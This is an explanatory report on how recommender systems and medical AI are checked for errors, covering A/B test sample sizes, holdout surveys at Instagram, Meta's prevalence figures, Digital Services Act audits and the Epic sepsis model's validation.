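Leaving race out of an algorithm's inputs does not reliably remove bias. The cost algorithm excluded race and was still biased. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* examined a different risk algorithm, where records of family history were less complete for Black participants. Without race as an input, the algorithm underestimated Black participants' risk. Including race raised their share of the half of participants with the highest predicted risk from 66.1% to 74.4%, and the predictions matched outcomes better. In *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, Coots, Linn and colleagues reviewed seven disputed healthcare algorithms and concluded that popular fairness corrections can worsen outcomes for patients of every race. They recommend judging a correction by its effect on patients' outcomes, which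 a hospital can do only if it records those outcomes for each group.

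## How platforms look for errors in their own recommender systems

Platforms check a change to a recommender before launch, while it spreads to more users, and for months afterwards. These checks often find broken software. They are less reliable at finding harm from software that works as intended, because someone must first think to measure it.

### Checks before launch

Engineers first run the new version of the recommender on recorded page loads and compare its feeds with the old version's. No user sees these feeds. They can check that posts from blocked accounts are missing and that a post marked for demotion ranks lower than it would without the mark. These checks find a malfunction if someone has written a test for the rule it breaks.

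Tests on recorded user behavior reveal little about whether a recommender is optimizing for the wrong target, because a model can predict recorded viewing times perfectly and still promote videos that people regret watching. The records also contain no reactions to posts that earlier versions never displayed, so engineers have to release a new version to some users to find out how people react to its choices.

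### A/B tests and the number of users they need

In an A/B test, the company randomly assigns users to the old or new version and compares engagement between the two groups. It also compares guardrail metrics, which are measures it does not want to get worse, such as crashes, blocked accounts or reports per user. A company might cancel a launch that raised viewing time by 1% but also raised reports by 5%.

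A/B tests catch many malfunctions that the earlier checks missed. They can show that a recommender is optimizing for the wrong target only if the company also measures something closer to what people need, such as whether they were glad to have seen a post. A test can estimate the size of a contested effect, but the company still has to decide whether the effect is acceptable.

Rare harms require enormous tests. A common approximation for the number of users in each group is:

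n = 16p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the share of users who normally suffer the harm, and d is the change in that share that the test should detect. The formula gives 80% power at the 5% significance level, which means the test would detect a real change of size d four times out of five, and would wrongly detect a change one time in 20 when the new version made no difference.

With n users in each group, the difference between the groups has a standard error of √(2p(1 − p)/n). For 80% power, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives a factor of 2 × 2.8², or about 15.7, which rounds to 16.

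Suppose a harm affects 1 user in 10,000 and the new version raises that rate by 10%. Then p is 0.0001 and d is 0.00001, so n is 16 × 0.0001 × 0.9999 / 0.00001², or about 16 million users per group.

| Users normally harmed | Rise to detect | Users needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10% | 14,400 |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 158,400 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 640,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 16 million |
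| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 1.6 billion |

Meta could run that test, because two groups of 16 million make up about 1% of Instagram's 3 billion monthly users. Few outsiders could, since paying 32 million people one dollar each would cost $32 million. Even the Prosocial Ranking Challenge had only 9,386 participants. The harm still matters, because a 10% rise across all of Instagram would affect about 30,000 more people.

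A platform's test can be too small to detect an increase in a rare harm. If the harm affects 1 in 10,000 users, a test with a million users per group would have about 100 cases among people on the old version, and it would reliably detect only a rise of about 40%. A team that found no significant increase may have had little chance of finding one. Adding guardrail measures makes false alarms more likely. If a company checks 20 unrelated measures, there is a 64% chance that at least one will cross the 5% significance threshold by luck. A stricter threshold would prevent most of these false alarms, but the test would then need even more users.

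### What A/B tests miss

Some effects pass from one group to the other. Suppose Instagram tested a feature that helped adults find new accounts, and the adults who had it sent teenagers twice as many unwanted messages. Those messages would reach teenagers in both groups, so comparing the teenagers in each group would show no difference. Instagram has reason to worry about this type of harm, because in a 2021 internal survey that it had to disclose in a lawsuit, 93.8% of unwanted sexual advances came from strangers (Instagram, 2024). A platform can reduce this spillover by assigning whole countries or communities to each version, but the test is then less precise because there are far fewer communities than users.

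Other effects appear only after the test has ended. A slightly more tiring feed might take several months to drive people away, and the company would have launched it long before then.

The most basic limit is that a test cannot detect a harm nobody measures. Arturo Bejar led Facebook's work on protecting users until 2015 and advised Instagram's wellbeing team from 2019 to 2021. In *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023), he told a US Senate subcommittee that Meta's managers could not understand problems that its systems were not designed to measure. He has campaigned for regulation of the company since leaving, but his point is hard to dispute. If an A/B test does not measure whether the feed makes people feel worse about their bodies, a version that has this effect can pass every guardrail.

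### Gradual release, holdout groups and alarms

A version that passes its A/B test usually goes to a small share of users, then to larger ones. This gradual release can reveal malfunctions that occur only on old phones, in rarely tested languages or when the servers are busy. It also limits how many people a fault affects before engineers stop it. If the company watches the same measures as in the A/B test, gradual release is no better at revealing that the system is optimizing for the wrong target.

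A company can find slow effects by keeping some users on an older version of the system for months. Comparing this holdout group with other users also shows the combined effect of many small changes. If 50 launches each raised a harm by 0.2%, together they would raise it by about 10%, but each launch's A/B test would probably miss such a small increase. If the company asks both groups about their experiences, a holdout can also help it discover that the system is optimizing for the wrong target, or measure an effect that people dispute. A holdout can still miss effects that spread from one user to another.

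Instagram did ask both groups in its 2021 survey. The holdout group had not received the changes that Instagram's wellbeing teams made in the first half of that year. The researchers wanted to detect a difference of one percentage point between this group and everyone else. For a problem that affects 13% of users, the formula above requires about 18,000 answers per group. The survey asked each respondent about only five of the 22 problems, chosen at random, so each group needed about 80,000 people. *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*, a summary by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, puts the total at almost 240,000.

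People with the newer version were less likely to have seen disturbing violence or to have had trouble posting, but more likely to worry about how Instagram used their data. An A/B test that measured only engagement would probably have missed that worry.

Anomaly alarms continuously compare each new measurement with recent ones and alert an engineer if the value jumps. They are good at detecting sudden malfunctions. In late 2025, for example, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of posts that Meta removed by mistake, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Meta does not explain how it noticed, but an alarm on successful appeals could detect a jump like that. A wrong target rarely triggers an alarm, because it affects the earlier measurements as well as the new ones.

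### What users report and what Meta counts

User surveys are the most direct way to find out that a recommender is optimizing for the wrong target, because they cover experiences that engagement signals do not record. They can also show how much people disagree about a contested effect. Meta runs such surveys, but the figure it publishes regularly is prevalence, the share of content views that go to content that breaks its rules. Meta estimates this share by labeling a sample of views.

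The two measures give very different impressions:

| Harm | Share of views that broke Meta's rules | Share of users who said they had seen it |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.10–0.11% (2020) | 19.3% on Instagram, 17.6% on Facebook |
| Nudity | 0.09–0.11% on Instagram (late 2025) | 19% of Instagram users aged 13–15 (2021) |
| Bullying | 0.07–0.08% on Facebook (early 2025) | 27.2% of Instagram users aged 13–15, in one week (2021) |

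The hate speech figures come from a complaint by 33 US states, as reported by Social Media Today and Business Insider. The survey figure for nudity comes from Reuters' *Meta survey found 19% of young teen Instagram users saw unwanted nude* (2026), and the prevalence figure comes from Meta's integrity reports. The bullying figures come from the Tennessee Attorney General and Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. The last two rows are only rough comparisons because their figures come from different years and, for bullying, different platforms.

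Much of the gap between a very low prevalence of harmful content and the large share of users who see it comes from the number of posts each user views. Suppose 0.105% of views contain hate speech, spread evenly. Someone who sees 200 posts a week then has a 1 − 0.99895^200, or 19%, chance of seeing at least one hateful post that week. For someone who sees 1,000 posts, the chance is 65%. Prevalence may help Meta judge how well it enforces its rules, but a parent would learn more from the share of teenagers who see harmful content.

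The measures also define harm differently. The survey asked users whether they had seen anyone discriminate against people because of their identity, which covers more than the hate speech that Meta prohibits. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, bullying prevalence counts only cases that reviewers can recognise without a deeper understanding of the context, so it leaves out a cruel joke that only classmates would understand. Bejar testified that when he worked at Facebook, well over 90% of the problems people reported did not break its rules. In half of the cases that teenagers described as most intense, the post seemed harmless to outsiders.

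User reports miss even more. Bejar told Meta's executives in 2021 that 51% of Instagram users had a bad experience each week, that 1% of those people reported it and that 2% of the reports led to a removal. At those rates, 200 of every million people with a bad experience would get the post removed. A fall in reports could mean that the feed had improved or that people had stopped reporting bad experiences.

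Reuters reports that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, defended the company's general practice of not sharing survey results by calling self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic". The 2021 survey has weaknesses. Its list of 22 problems included app crashes and too many advertisements, so the 51% does not measure harm in the usual sense. About a third of respondents quit before the final question, which asked their age, so the figures for teenagers could be wrong if those who quit had different experiences from those who finished. The researchers first estimated that 24.4% of users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week, then revised this to 13%.

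Mosseri's objection is weaker when researchers compare a holdout group with everyone else. If people exaggerate or misremember equally in both groups, the errors largely cancel out. Instagram staff also seem to have trusted such surveys. Business Insider reports that an internal memo called an earlier survey "our north star".

Prevalence also depends on human judgement. On Facebook, the published figure for violent and graphic content was 0.06–0.07% at the end of 2024. By the second quarter of 2026 it had risen to 0.20–0.21%, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes an earlier part of the rise largely to changes in how reviewers label the samples. Meta attributes the latest part to real-world events. Readers can't tell from these figures how much more violent content people saw.

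Meta paid the accounting firm Ernst & Young to check its figures for late 2021, and the firm's report is included in Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022). Accountants can check whether a company calculated a number the way it claims to, which helps find measurement errors, but they would not normally judge whether the number captures what hurts people.

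Meta has begun using AI to help measure the prevalence of posts that break its rules, and it also uses language models to find those posts. If the same models did both jobs, they could miss the same posts both times, and the published prevalence figure would be too low.

Finding a harm in a survey does not ensure that anyone corrects it. Bejar emailed his findings to Mark Zuckerberg in October 2021 and says he never got a reply. The next month Meta began publishing the prevalence of bullying, which *Our Approach to Addressing Bullying and Harassment* (Davis and Bhattacharyya, 2021) described as a benchmark for the company's progress. It did not publish the survey's much higher figures. MLex (2026) describes trial evidence that Instagram employees complained in 2023 that company lawyers had redacted critical information about teenagers' safety before it went to Mosseri. Meta denies neglecting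 its surveys, and a spokesman quoted in *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens* (2023) said that it acts on both surveys and prevalence.

### Rollback and Facebook's ranking fault

When engineers suspect that a new release is faulty, they can restore the previous version, which is called a rollback. A rollback corrects malfunctions rather than finding them, although it can help confirm a cause. If a problem disappears when the new version is removed, that version probably caused it. A rollback does not undo earlier effects on users, who may keep following accounts that the faulty version recommended. It also does not help when both versions optimize for the same wrong target.

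Engineers also need to know which change to reverse. Facebook's engineers did not know which one when a ranking bug spread misinformation in 2021. The bug dated from 2019, but nobody noticed its effects until October 2021, according to Protocol's *Facebook boosted harmful posts due to 'massive ranking failure' bug* (2022).

Heath (2022), in *Facebook News Feed bug mistakenly elevates misinformation, Russian state media*, used a leaked internal report to describe how engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the News Feed. The ranking software should have demoted these posts, which outside fact-checkers had reviewed, but it spread them more widely, increasing their views by as much as 30% worldwide. The engineers could not find the cause, and the surges kept returning. Carpenter (2022), in *Another Facebook mishap proves it's too big to manage*, writes that the fault took six months to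 correct.

In the internal report, engineers called the episode a "massive ranking failure" and put the share of views at risk at up to 50%. This probably means that the fault could have affected up to half of the views, not that half of them were of harmful posts.

This was a malfunction, because Facebook had specified that these posts should move down. The engineers noticed the surge quickly enough but had difficulty explaining it. Returning to a version from a week or a month earlier would not have removed the bug, which was two years old. Routinely comparing posts marked for demotion with similar unmarked posts might have exposed the fault sooner and made it easier to trace.

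The public learned about the fault from Heath's article on March 31, 2022, about a week after the report circulated inside the company. Meta's spokesman, Joe Osborne, said engineers had traced the fault to a software bug and fixed it. He said it had no "meaningful, long-term impact on our metrics" (Futurism) and that the article "vastly overstated" the bug (TechHQ, 2022). Meta did not explain what the bug was.

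Osborne's statement could be true even if the harm was large, because a long-term average can hide a temporary fault. Suppose posts marked for demotion normally got 0.10% of views and a two-week surge raised this to 0.13%. The average for the quarter would be about 0.105%, close to normal. But on a feed with 10 billion views a day, the surge would have added 42 million views of those posts.

### Violent videos on Instagram Reels

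On February 26, 2025, Instagram users complained that Reels, the app's feed of short videos, was recommending gore and extreme violence. Some posted their complaints on X. Meta has not disclosed when the fault began or whether its own alarms detected it before users did.

Meta told Business Insider that same Wednesday that it had fixed the error, according to The Express Tribune's *Meta Apologizes for Surge of Graphic Content on Instagram Reels* (2025). The company apologised for "an error" that had caused some users to see videos that Reels should not have recommended. CBS News' *Meta apologizes for error that exposed some Instagram users to violent content* notes that Meta gave no details about the nature of the problem.

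Meta said this was a malfunction but did not state the cause. CBS News reports that the videos carried a "sensitive content" label. Users also saw gore with Instagram's content filter on its strictest setting, according to PetaPixel's *Meta Apologizes for Recommending Violent Content to Instagram Users* (2025). Instagram had therefore identified at least some of the videos as sensitive, so the fault may have been in the step that should have kept labelled videos out of feeds. A check before launch could test that step, but without knowing the cause, nobody outside Meta can tell whether such a check existed or failed.

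Users could recognise the Reels error because a video of someone dying is shocking by itself, but nobody scrolling through Facebook in 2021 could have known that a false story was reaching 30% more people than it should. Even with Reels, complaints showed the type of error but not its size. PetaPixel reports that some of the videos had millions of views and that Instagram declined to say how many people were affected.

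## How outsiders audit recommender systems

An audit is a structured examination of a system by someone who does not run it, to test whether it meets a stated standard. Researchers, journalists and campaign groups audit recommender systems, usually without the company's help. The EU's Digital Services Act also makes the largest platforms hire an independent auditor every year. These auditors can see company records that outside researchers can't, but they have done little of the feed testing that those researchers often do.

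### Five methods

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated test accounts | Invented profiles and scripted actions, such as watching every gaming video to the end | The posts or advertisements each account receives | Scripts don't behave like people, and a few accounts cover few situations |
| Donated data | Copies of their own history that users download and hand over | What real people saw and did | Volunteers may differ from other users, and the files may leave out what researchers need |
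| Browser extensions | Real users' browsing, recorded as it happens | The feed as the user saw it, in order | Extensions usually miss what people see in phone apps |
| Data requested from the platform | A research question and an application | Records of far more people than would volunteer | The company prepares the data, and researchers may not know what is missing |
| Inspection of code | The ranking software and its settings | The rules and weights that order the feed | Without the users' data and the trained model, nobody can tell who will see what |

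Test accounts are useful for finding causes. If two groups of accounts differ only in their stated age, a large and repeated difference between their feeds very probably comes from the age. But researchers can't use test accounts to measure how many people have the same experience, and donated data and browser extensions are better for that. Suppose a campaign group suspects that a video app recommends gambling clips to teenagers. The group could use test accounts to establish whether the app will do so, and donated histories to count how many teenagers in a sample received the clips.

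The academics who worked with Meta to study Facebook's feed during the 2020 election had access that no outsider could get, but Meta changed its ranking while their experiment was running.

### What test accounts can prove

TikTok has given users reasons for its recommendations. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík et al., 2026) cites an audit that checked these reasons using accounts that had never commented. TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed these accounts.

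This audit didn't need a second group of accounts for comparison, because the correct figure was zero. It also hardly matters whether the accounts behaved like people, since the explanation is false for anyone who has never commented. The result doesn't measure how often real users get a false explanation, because most of them have probably commented on something. The audit also isn't easy to repeat, because some of the explanations had disappeared from the app by the time Solarova and colleagues wrote their paper.

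Most questions about a feed need a comparison group. For example, Solarova and colleagues propose a test of the Act's ban on using profiling to target advertisements at minors. Researchers would create two groups of accounts, one with stated ages of 14 to 17 and the other 18 to 25, with the same mix of interests, genders and locations. Each account would search for and watch videos about its interest, then use the platform for up to an hour a day for 20 days. The researchers would count the advertisements related to each account's interest. If the minors' accounts did not receive significantly fewer of these than the adults' accounts, the researchers would conclude that the platform profiles minors.

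That last step is a mistake, because a small audit may miss a real difference. Suppose the platform ignores minors' interests completely, so that 10% of their advertisements match their interests by chance, compared with 15% for adults. If the rate varies between accounts with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the difference between groups of 10 accounts each has a standard error of 10 × √(2/10), or about 4.5 points. The 5-point difference would usually not be significant, and the researchers would wrongly accuse the platform. With 100 accounts per group, the standard error would be about 1.4 points and the platform would usually pass.

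A large audit could make the opposite error. If 30% of adults' advertisements and 20% of minors' matched their interests, the minors' rate would be significantly lower but still twice the rate expected by chance. A better test would compare minors with other minors, by counting the gaming advertisements shown to accounts that had watched gaming videos and to accounts that had watched beauty videos. Both groups would have to watch the same videos during the count, because a platform can match an advertisement to the video beside it without profiling the viewer.

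### Do test accounts behave like people?

Test accounts don't currently behave much like real users. Solarova and colleagues, who advocate auditing with them, acknowledge this, and also that researchers script the accounts by intuition and that other teams often can't replicate the results. Seemingly small choices, such as how long each session lasts, can change an audit's conclusion.

Whether an unrealistic script matters depends on what the audit is testing. Suppose 100 test accounts watch every dieting video to the end and skip everything else, and within a day most of their feeds consist of dieting videos. This would show that the platform has no effective limit on such videos for accounts like these, but not that many teenagers have such feeds, because most teenagers also watch other kinds of videos. Test accounts are well suited to checking claims like the European Commission's preliminary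 view, described in ČT24's *TikTok porušuje nařízení a vede uživatele do „králičích nor“, míní EK*, that TikTok's "not interested" button may not be enough to change the feed. Auditors can compare an account whose script presses the button a hundred times with an identical account whose script never presses it.

Researchers could make the test accounts more realistic by replaying viewing histories donated by real users. This would work for the first few videos, but the feed would soon show the test account something the donor never saw. The script running the account would then have to guess how the donor would have reacted.

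### What the Digital Services Act requires

Six of the Act's articles matter most for recommender systems:

- Article 27 requires platforms to explain in plain language which criteria matter most in their ranking, and why. Where users can choose between rankings, the choice must be easy to find and change.
- Article 34 requires very large platforms to assess their systemic risks every year, and also before they launch a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks.
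- Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures.
- Article 37 requires an independent audit at least once a year.
- Article 38 requires at least one feed that does not use profiling, such as one that orders posts by date.
- Article 40 requires very large platforms to give approved researchers access to data.

By August 31, 2026, the European Commission had designated 28 platforms and search engines as very large, according to National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* (2026). ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox have until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties. ChatGPT counts as a search engine under the Act because it can search the web.

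Articles 27 and 38 require platforms to explain their ranking criteria and offer a feed without profiling, but a platform could comply with both and still run a harmful default feed. Holznagel, in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, therefore considers them "nice to have" and sees Articles 34 and 35 as the real means of reducing harm from ranking. That seems right, since few people read these explanations. But Articles 34 and 35 are much vaguer. Nobody has defined how much risk to public debate is too much, while an auditor can check in minutes whether a feed without profiling exists.

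### Researchers' access to data

The detailed rules for Article 40 of the Digital Services Act came into force on October 29, 2025. They allow researchers at recognised institutions to apply for data that platforms do not publish, if they need it to study systemic risks. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* explains that researchers can deal with platforms and national regulators through a shared online portal. Platforms must also publish information about the data they hold, which helps researchers learn what they can request.

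The audits published in late 2025 do not show how platforms treat these requests. According to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), they cover a period before the rules applied, when no researcher made a request. Auditors marked the duties as not applicable for about half of the platforms, and for others they gave opinions on policies and procedures that nobody had used. Compact expects the new rules to affect the audits for 2025–2026, which should give auditors their first chance to compare those procedures with real requests.

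An older part of Article 40 also lets researchers collect data that is already public. In 2025, auditors reached no conclusion on this duty for 24% of the platforms they assessed, mainly because the Commission was investigating those platforms. The Commission was investigating TikTok over this type of access and, according to ČT24, issued preliminary findings in October 2025.

### What the hired auditors examined

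Nineteen platforms and search engines published their first audits at the end of 2024. The accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG did 17 of them, according to Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* They worked much as accountants do when checking a company's financial controls, inspecting documents and code samples, interviewing managers and watching staff carry out procedures. These techniques work well for a payment approval process, which usually stays the same until someone changes it, but they may be less suited to a recommender system, which can change every time its engineers retrain it.

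Auditors tested the same duty in different ways. Under Article 27, users must be able to choose between rankings where a platform offers several. Solarova and colleagues compared how auditors checked this on four platforms:

- On YouTube, EY compared the recommendations before and after a user changed the settings, and concluded that the settings had an influence. It did not report how much.
- On Facebook and Instagram, EY checked that the settings existed and were easy to reach.
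- On TikTok, KPMG could not get enough evidence to tell whether the settings had worked throughout the year, because the recommender system kept changing.

YouTube and Meta's platforms received positive conclusions from EY, while TikTok received a negative one from KPMG. KPMG seems to have asked a harder question than EY did, so the difference is poor evidence that TikTok's settings worked less well. An auditor that reports what it cannot establish may make its client look worse than a competitor whose auditor did not examine the same question.

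Definitions also varied. *From Ambiguity to Accountability* (Chapman, 2025) found that Pinterest took an "easily accessible" choice of ranking to mean one that first appears as a pop-up and takes one click. Snapchat took it to mean only that the tools were available to all users. The same platform could fail under the first definition and pass under the second. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* found a similar problem when it compared how auditors assessed a duty concerning influencers' paid posts on eight platforms. All eight passed, although the auditors seemed to disagree about what the duty was.

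In many cases the auditors let their clients define the Act's terms. Holznagel reports that EY's contract with Meta excluded opinions on legal interpretation. The Act requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content. Facebook set the threshold at seven violations in a year, after which it blocks the user for 24 hours. Holznagel considers this surprisingly lenient, but EY did not say whether it satisfied the law. The audit did make the threshold public, so others can object to it.

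For Articles 34 and 35, auditors mostly checked whether the platform had a documented process for assessing risks and had linked each risk to a countermeasure. They rarely checked whether the platform had identified the right risks. In its report on YouTube, EY also states that it gives no assurance about the "design, operation, and monitoring" of the algorithms. Holznagel found similar statements in the KPMG and Deloitte audits he read. An audit with that exclusion can't establish whether a recommender system promotes harmful videos.

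The evidence for these criticisms has limits. Solarova and colleagues read only the public versions of four reports, about 180 pages in total. The auditors may have described more thorough tests in confidential annexes, but readers of the public reports cannot tell whether they did.

### X changes its auditor

X hired FTI Consulting for its first audit. FTI was the only auditor in that round to give negative opinions on the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk. It reported that X had not properly examined how its recommender system, advertising, moderation and use of data affected those risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of the risks from data, but did not provide it.

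FTI also criticised X's treatment of its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, under which X leaves more borderline posts online but shows them to fewer people. X counted the policy only as a safeguard. FTI pointed out that leaving the posts up could also create risk, and expected X to assess both effects.

X did not carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties. According to Albert, X argued that the law was unclear and that the Commission, which was already investigating it, might disagree with FTI. For its second audit, X hired the accounting firm BDO, which gave no opinion on the duties under investigation.

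BDO's audit report, *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), covers 75 requirements. BDO's conclusion was positive or positive with comments for 51. For another 14, X reported that it had no occasion to use its procedures, so BDO examined only their design. Three of these 14 concern the suspension of people who repeatedly post illegal content or file unfounded complaints. X reported no such case in ten months, which is surprising for a network of its size. BDO did not test the remaining ten, which include the main duties on systemic risk and researchers' access to public data.

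BDO's overall opinion was "Negative" only because of these ten, and would otherwise have been "Positive with comments". BDO did not examine the areas where FTI had found serious faults, so its "Negative" opinion does not mean that both auditors found them.

Albert suspects that X chose BDO because it expected BDO to withhold these opinions. The timing supports him but does not prove the motive. The Act allows companies to change auditors, AliExpress also did so, and other EU laws require companies to rotate auditors to keep the two from becoming too friendly. Critical auditors don't always lose their clients. For example, FTI has rated Pornhub as failing to protect minors two years in a row (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*). But the company chooses and pays its auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient even if no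 client ever dismisses one for being strict.

### The second and third rounds

KPMG analysed the 23 audits published in late 2025. Nineteen services received a negative overall opinion, Snapchat received a positive one with comments, and only Stripchat received a fully positive one. Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion because of the number of investigations.

These overall opinions reveal little, because one negative conclusion is enough to make the whole opinion negative. Suppose an auditor assesses 70 duties and each has a 6% chance of a negative conclusion, independently of the others. The chance of avoiding them all is 0.94^70, or about 1%. The conclusions on individual duties are more informative:

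| Conclusions on individual duties | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

KPMG, one of the main auditors, describes this as steady improvement, and it benefits if the audits appear to work. Its figures come from public reports, so others can check them, and it also lists many weaknesses. The larger problem is that the figures seem to leave out duties on which auditors withheld an opinion, since each column already adds up to 100% without them.

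Leaving out duties without a conclusion can make results appear to improve. At the 2024 rates, 100 duties would receive 72 positive conclusions, 17 positive with comments and 11 negative. If auditors withheld 5 of the negative conclusions the next year and nothing else changed, the positive share of the remaining 95 would rise from 72% to 76% and the negative share would fall from 11% to 6%, although no platform had improved. X's change of auditor from FTI to BDO had this effect on its systemic-risk duties. The group of platforms also changed because four published audits for the first time. It is unclear how much of the actual trend these changes explain.

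KPMG includes withheld opinions when it breaks the 2025 results down by duty:

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the main ranking criteria (27.1) | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Offer a feed without profiling (38.1) | 77% | 18% | 0% | 5% |
| Identify and assess systemic risks (34.1) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Consider what influences those risks, such as the recommender system (34.2) | 41% | 36% | 5% | 18% |
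| Reduce the risks (35.1) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

The results are best for the duties that are easiest to check, but auditors can miss faults even there. Campaign groups complained that Facebook and Instagram did not save users' choice of the option without profiling. Holznagel notes that EY did not mention this problem in the first round. Anyone with a phone could have tested for it by selecting the option and reopening the app the next day.

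KPMG also concludes that platforms' methods for assessing systemic risk matured in 2025. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration*, which examined how the platforms' own assessments covered elections and public debate, found no substantive change. Both could be right, since a company can document its process better without learning anything new about its risks.

The third round began to appear in late 2026. Some companies had not released their reports by December 1, when Scott and Jahangir published their analysis, so they could not fully compare this round with the earlier ones. Most companies now measure their protection of children against guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025. The guidelines are not binding, but they give auditors a more definite standard than they had in the first round. Auditors can take a firm position on children's safety, as FTI did when it gave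 Pornhub a second negative rating. Pornhub had refused to verify ages across its site, and FTI rejected its argument that users would move to less safe sites and that checks would threaten adults' privacy.

### The auditors' defence and the critics' answer

Auditors have no settled benchmarks for systemic risk. Accountants checking a company's revenue can use detailed rules that their profession has developed over decades, but nobody has agreed on how to measure a feed's effect on public debate or how large an effect a platform must prevent. BDO warns that different but acceptable ways of measuring can produce materially different results. If each auditor set its own threshold, a platform might pass or fail depending on which auditor it hired.

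Holznagel replies that auditors who adopt the platform's interpretation of the law are checking compliance with that interpretation instead of with the law. He would welcome some disagreement between auditors, as there is between lower courts, because it would help clarify what the law requires. An auditor could also report results under both the company's benchmark and the auditor's own, so that readers would know how much the conclusion depended on the choice of benchmark.

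Auditors have a weaker defence for withholding opinions. In the first round, they gave no opinion on whether AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok met the main systemic-risk duties, because the Commission was investigating them. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO had advised auditors to withhold opinions in many such cases because the Commission might have evidence they had not seen. Albert thinks auditors also fear legal claims if the Commission later contradicts them.

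Those fears may be reasonable, but Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that allows auditors to withhold an opinion on a duty that is under investigation. FTI gave its opinion on X in the same situation. An auditor can also limit its conclusion to the evidence it examined. If auditors wait for every investigation and appeal to end, the platforms that most need scrutiny could go without it for years. The Commission could help by stating whether auditors may withhold these opinions.

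### Adding technical tests

Solarova and colleagues want auditors to run test accounts alongside the usual inspection of documents. The accounts could run for weeks, which would help with a problem KPMG could not solve at TikTok, where settings might work in March and fail after an update in May. If every auditor used the same scripts and measures, results for different platforms would also be comparable. Auditors would still need conventional inspection to check duties such as handling complaints, which test accounts would cover poorly. Chapman suggests a simpler start, in which other auditors copy EY's comparison of YouTube's recommendations before and after a change of settings.

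Hired auditors could do this better than outside researchers, because the Act entitles them to all relevant data. They could compare the test accounts' feeds with those of real users who had watched similar videos, and correct the scripts if the feeds differed. They could also use the platforms' own surveys and experiments, though Chapman found little sign of these in the first audits.

Such tests take time and money. Even FTI had to abandon the detailed testing it had planned for X's recommender system because it lacked the resources, according to Chapman. A regulator could require a minimum set of tests so that a thorough auditor would not lose clients to a cheaper one. It would also have to set the standard for passing them. Test accounts could show that a 14-year-old who watches dieting videos gets 40 more of them a day, but an auditor could not call this a failure until someone had decided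 how many are acceptable.

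## How hospitals and manufacturers monitor medical AI in use

Hospitals can often check a medical AI system's predictions against patient records that show who later became ill. This gives them an advantage over auditors of social media feeds. The comparison is still difficult because some outcomes take years to appear, and a useful alert may lead to treatment that prevents the predicted illness.

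### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems supplies electronic record software to more than half of American hospitals. In 2018 it released a model that recalculated each patient's risk of sepsis several times an hour, and hundreds of hospitals began using it. Three years later, researchers at the University of Michigan published what they called the first independent validation of the model.

University of Michigan researchers compared the scores from Epic's sepsis prediction model with the outcomes of 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 (7%) of these hospitalisations. At the threshold the hospital used, the model detected 33% of the sepsis cases and only 12% of its alerts were right, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. It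 flagged 18% of all hospitalisations but missed 1,709 cases of sepsis. The cases it found included 183 patients who had not received antibiotics in time, or about one for every 38 patients flagged.

The researchers also calculated the AUROC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to how Epic defined sepsis during development. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, which trains a model to predict sepsis that doctors have already noticed.

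Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher one would give ward staff fewer false alarms. It added that the model would probably have identified the 183 patients, who might otherwise have been missed (Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). The second point is fair if staff had time to check the other patients. The first is weaker, because the model already missed two thirds of the cases and would have missed more at a higher threshold. Raising the threshold also could not have improved the AUROC, which does not depend on it.

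A later study at the same medical centre tested whether the model was relying on doctors' suspicions. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined 77,582 hospitalisations. They first removed predictions made after the patient met the criteria for sepsis, then those made after the first sign of treatment, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood culture.

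| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

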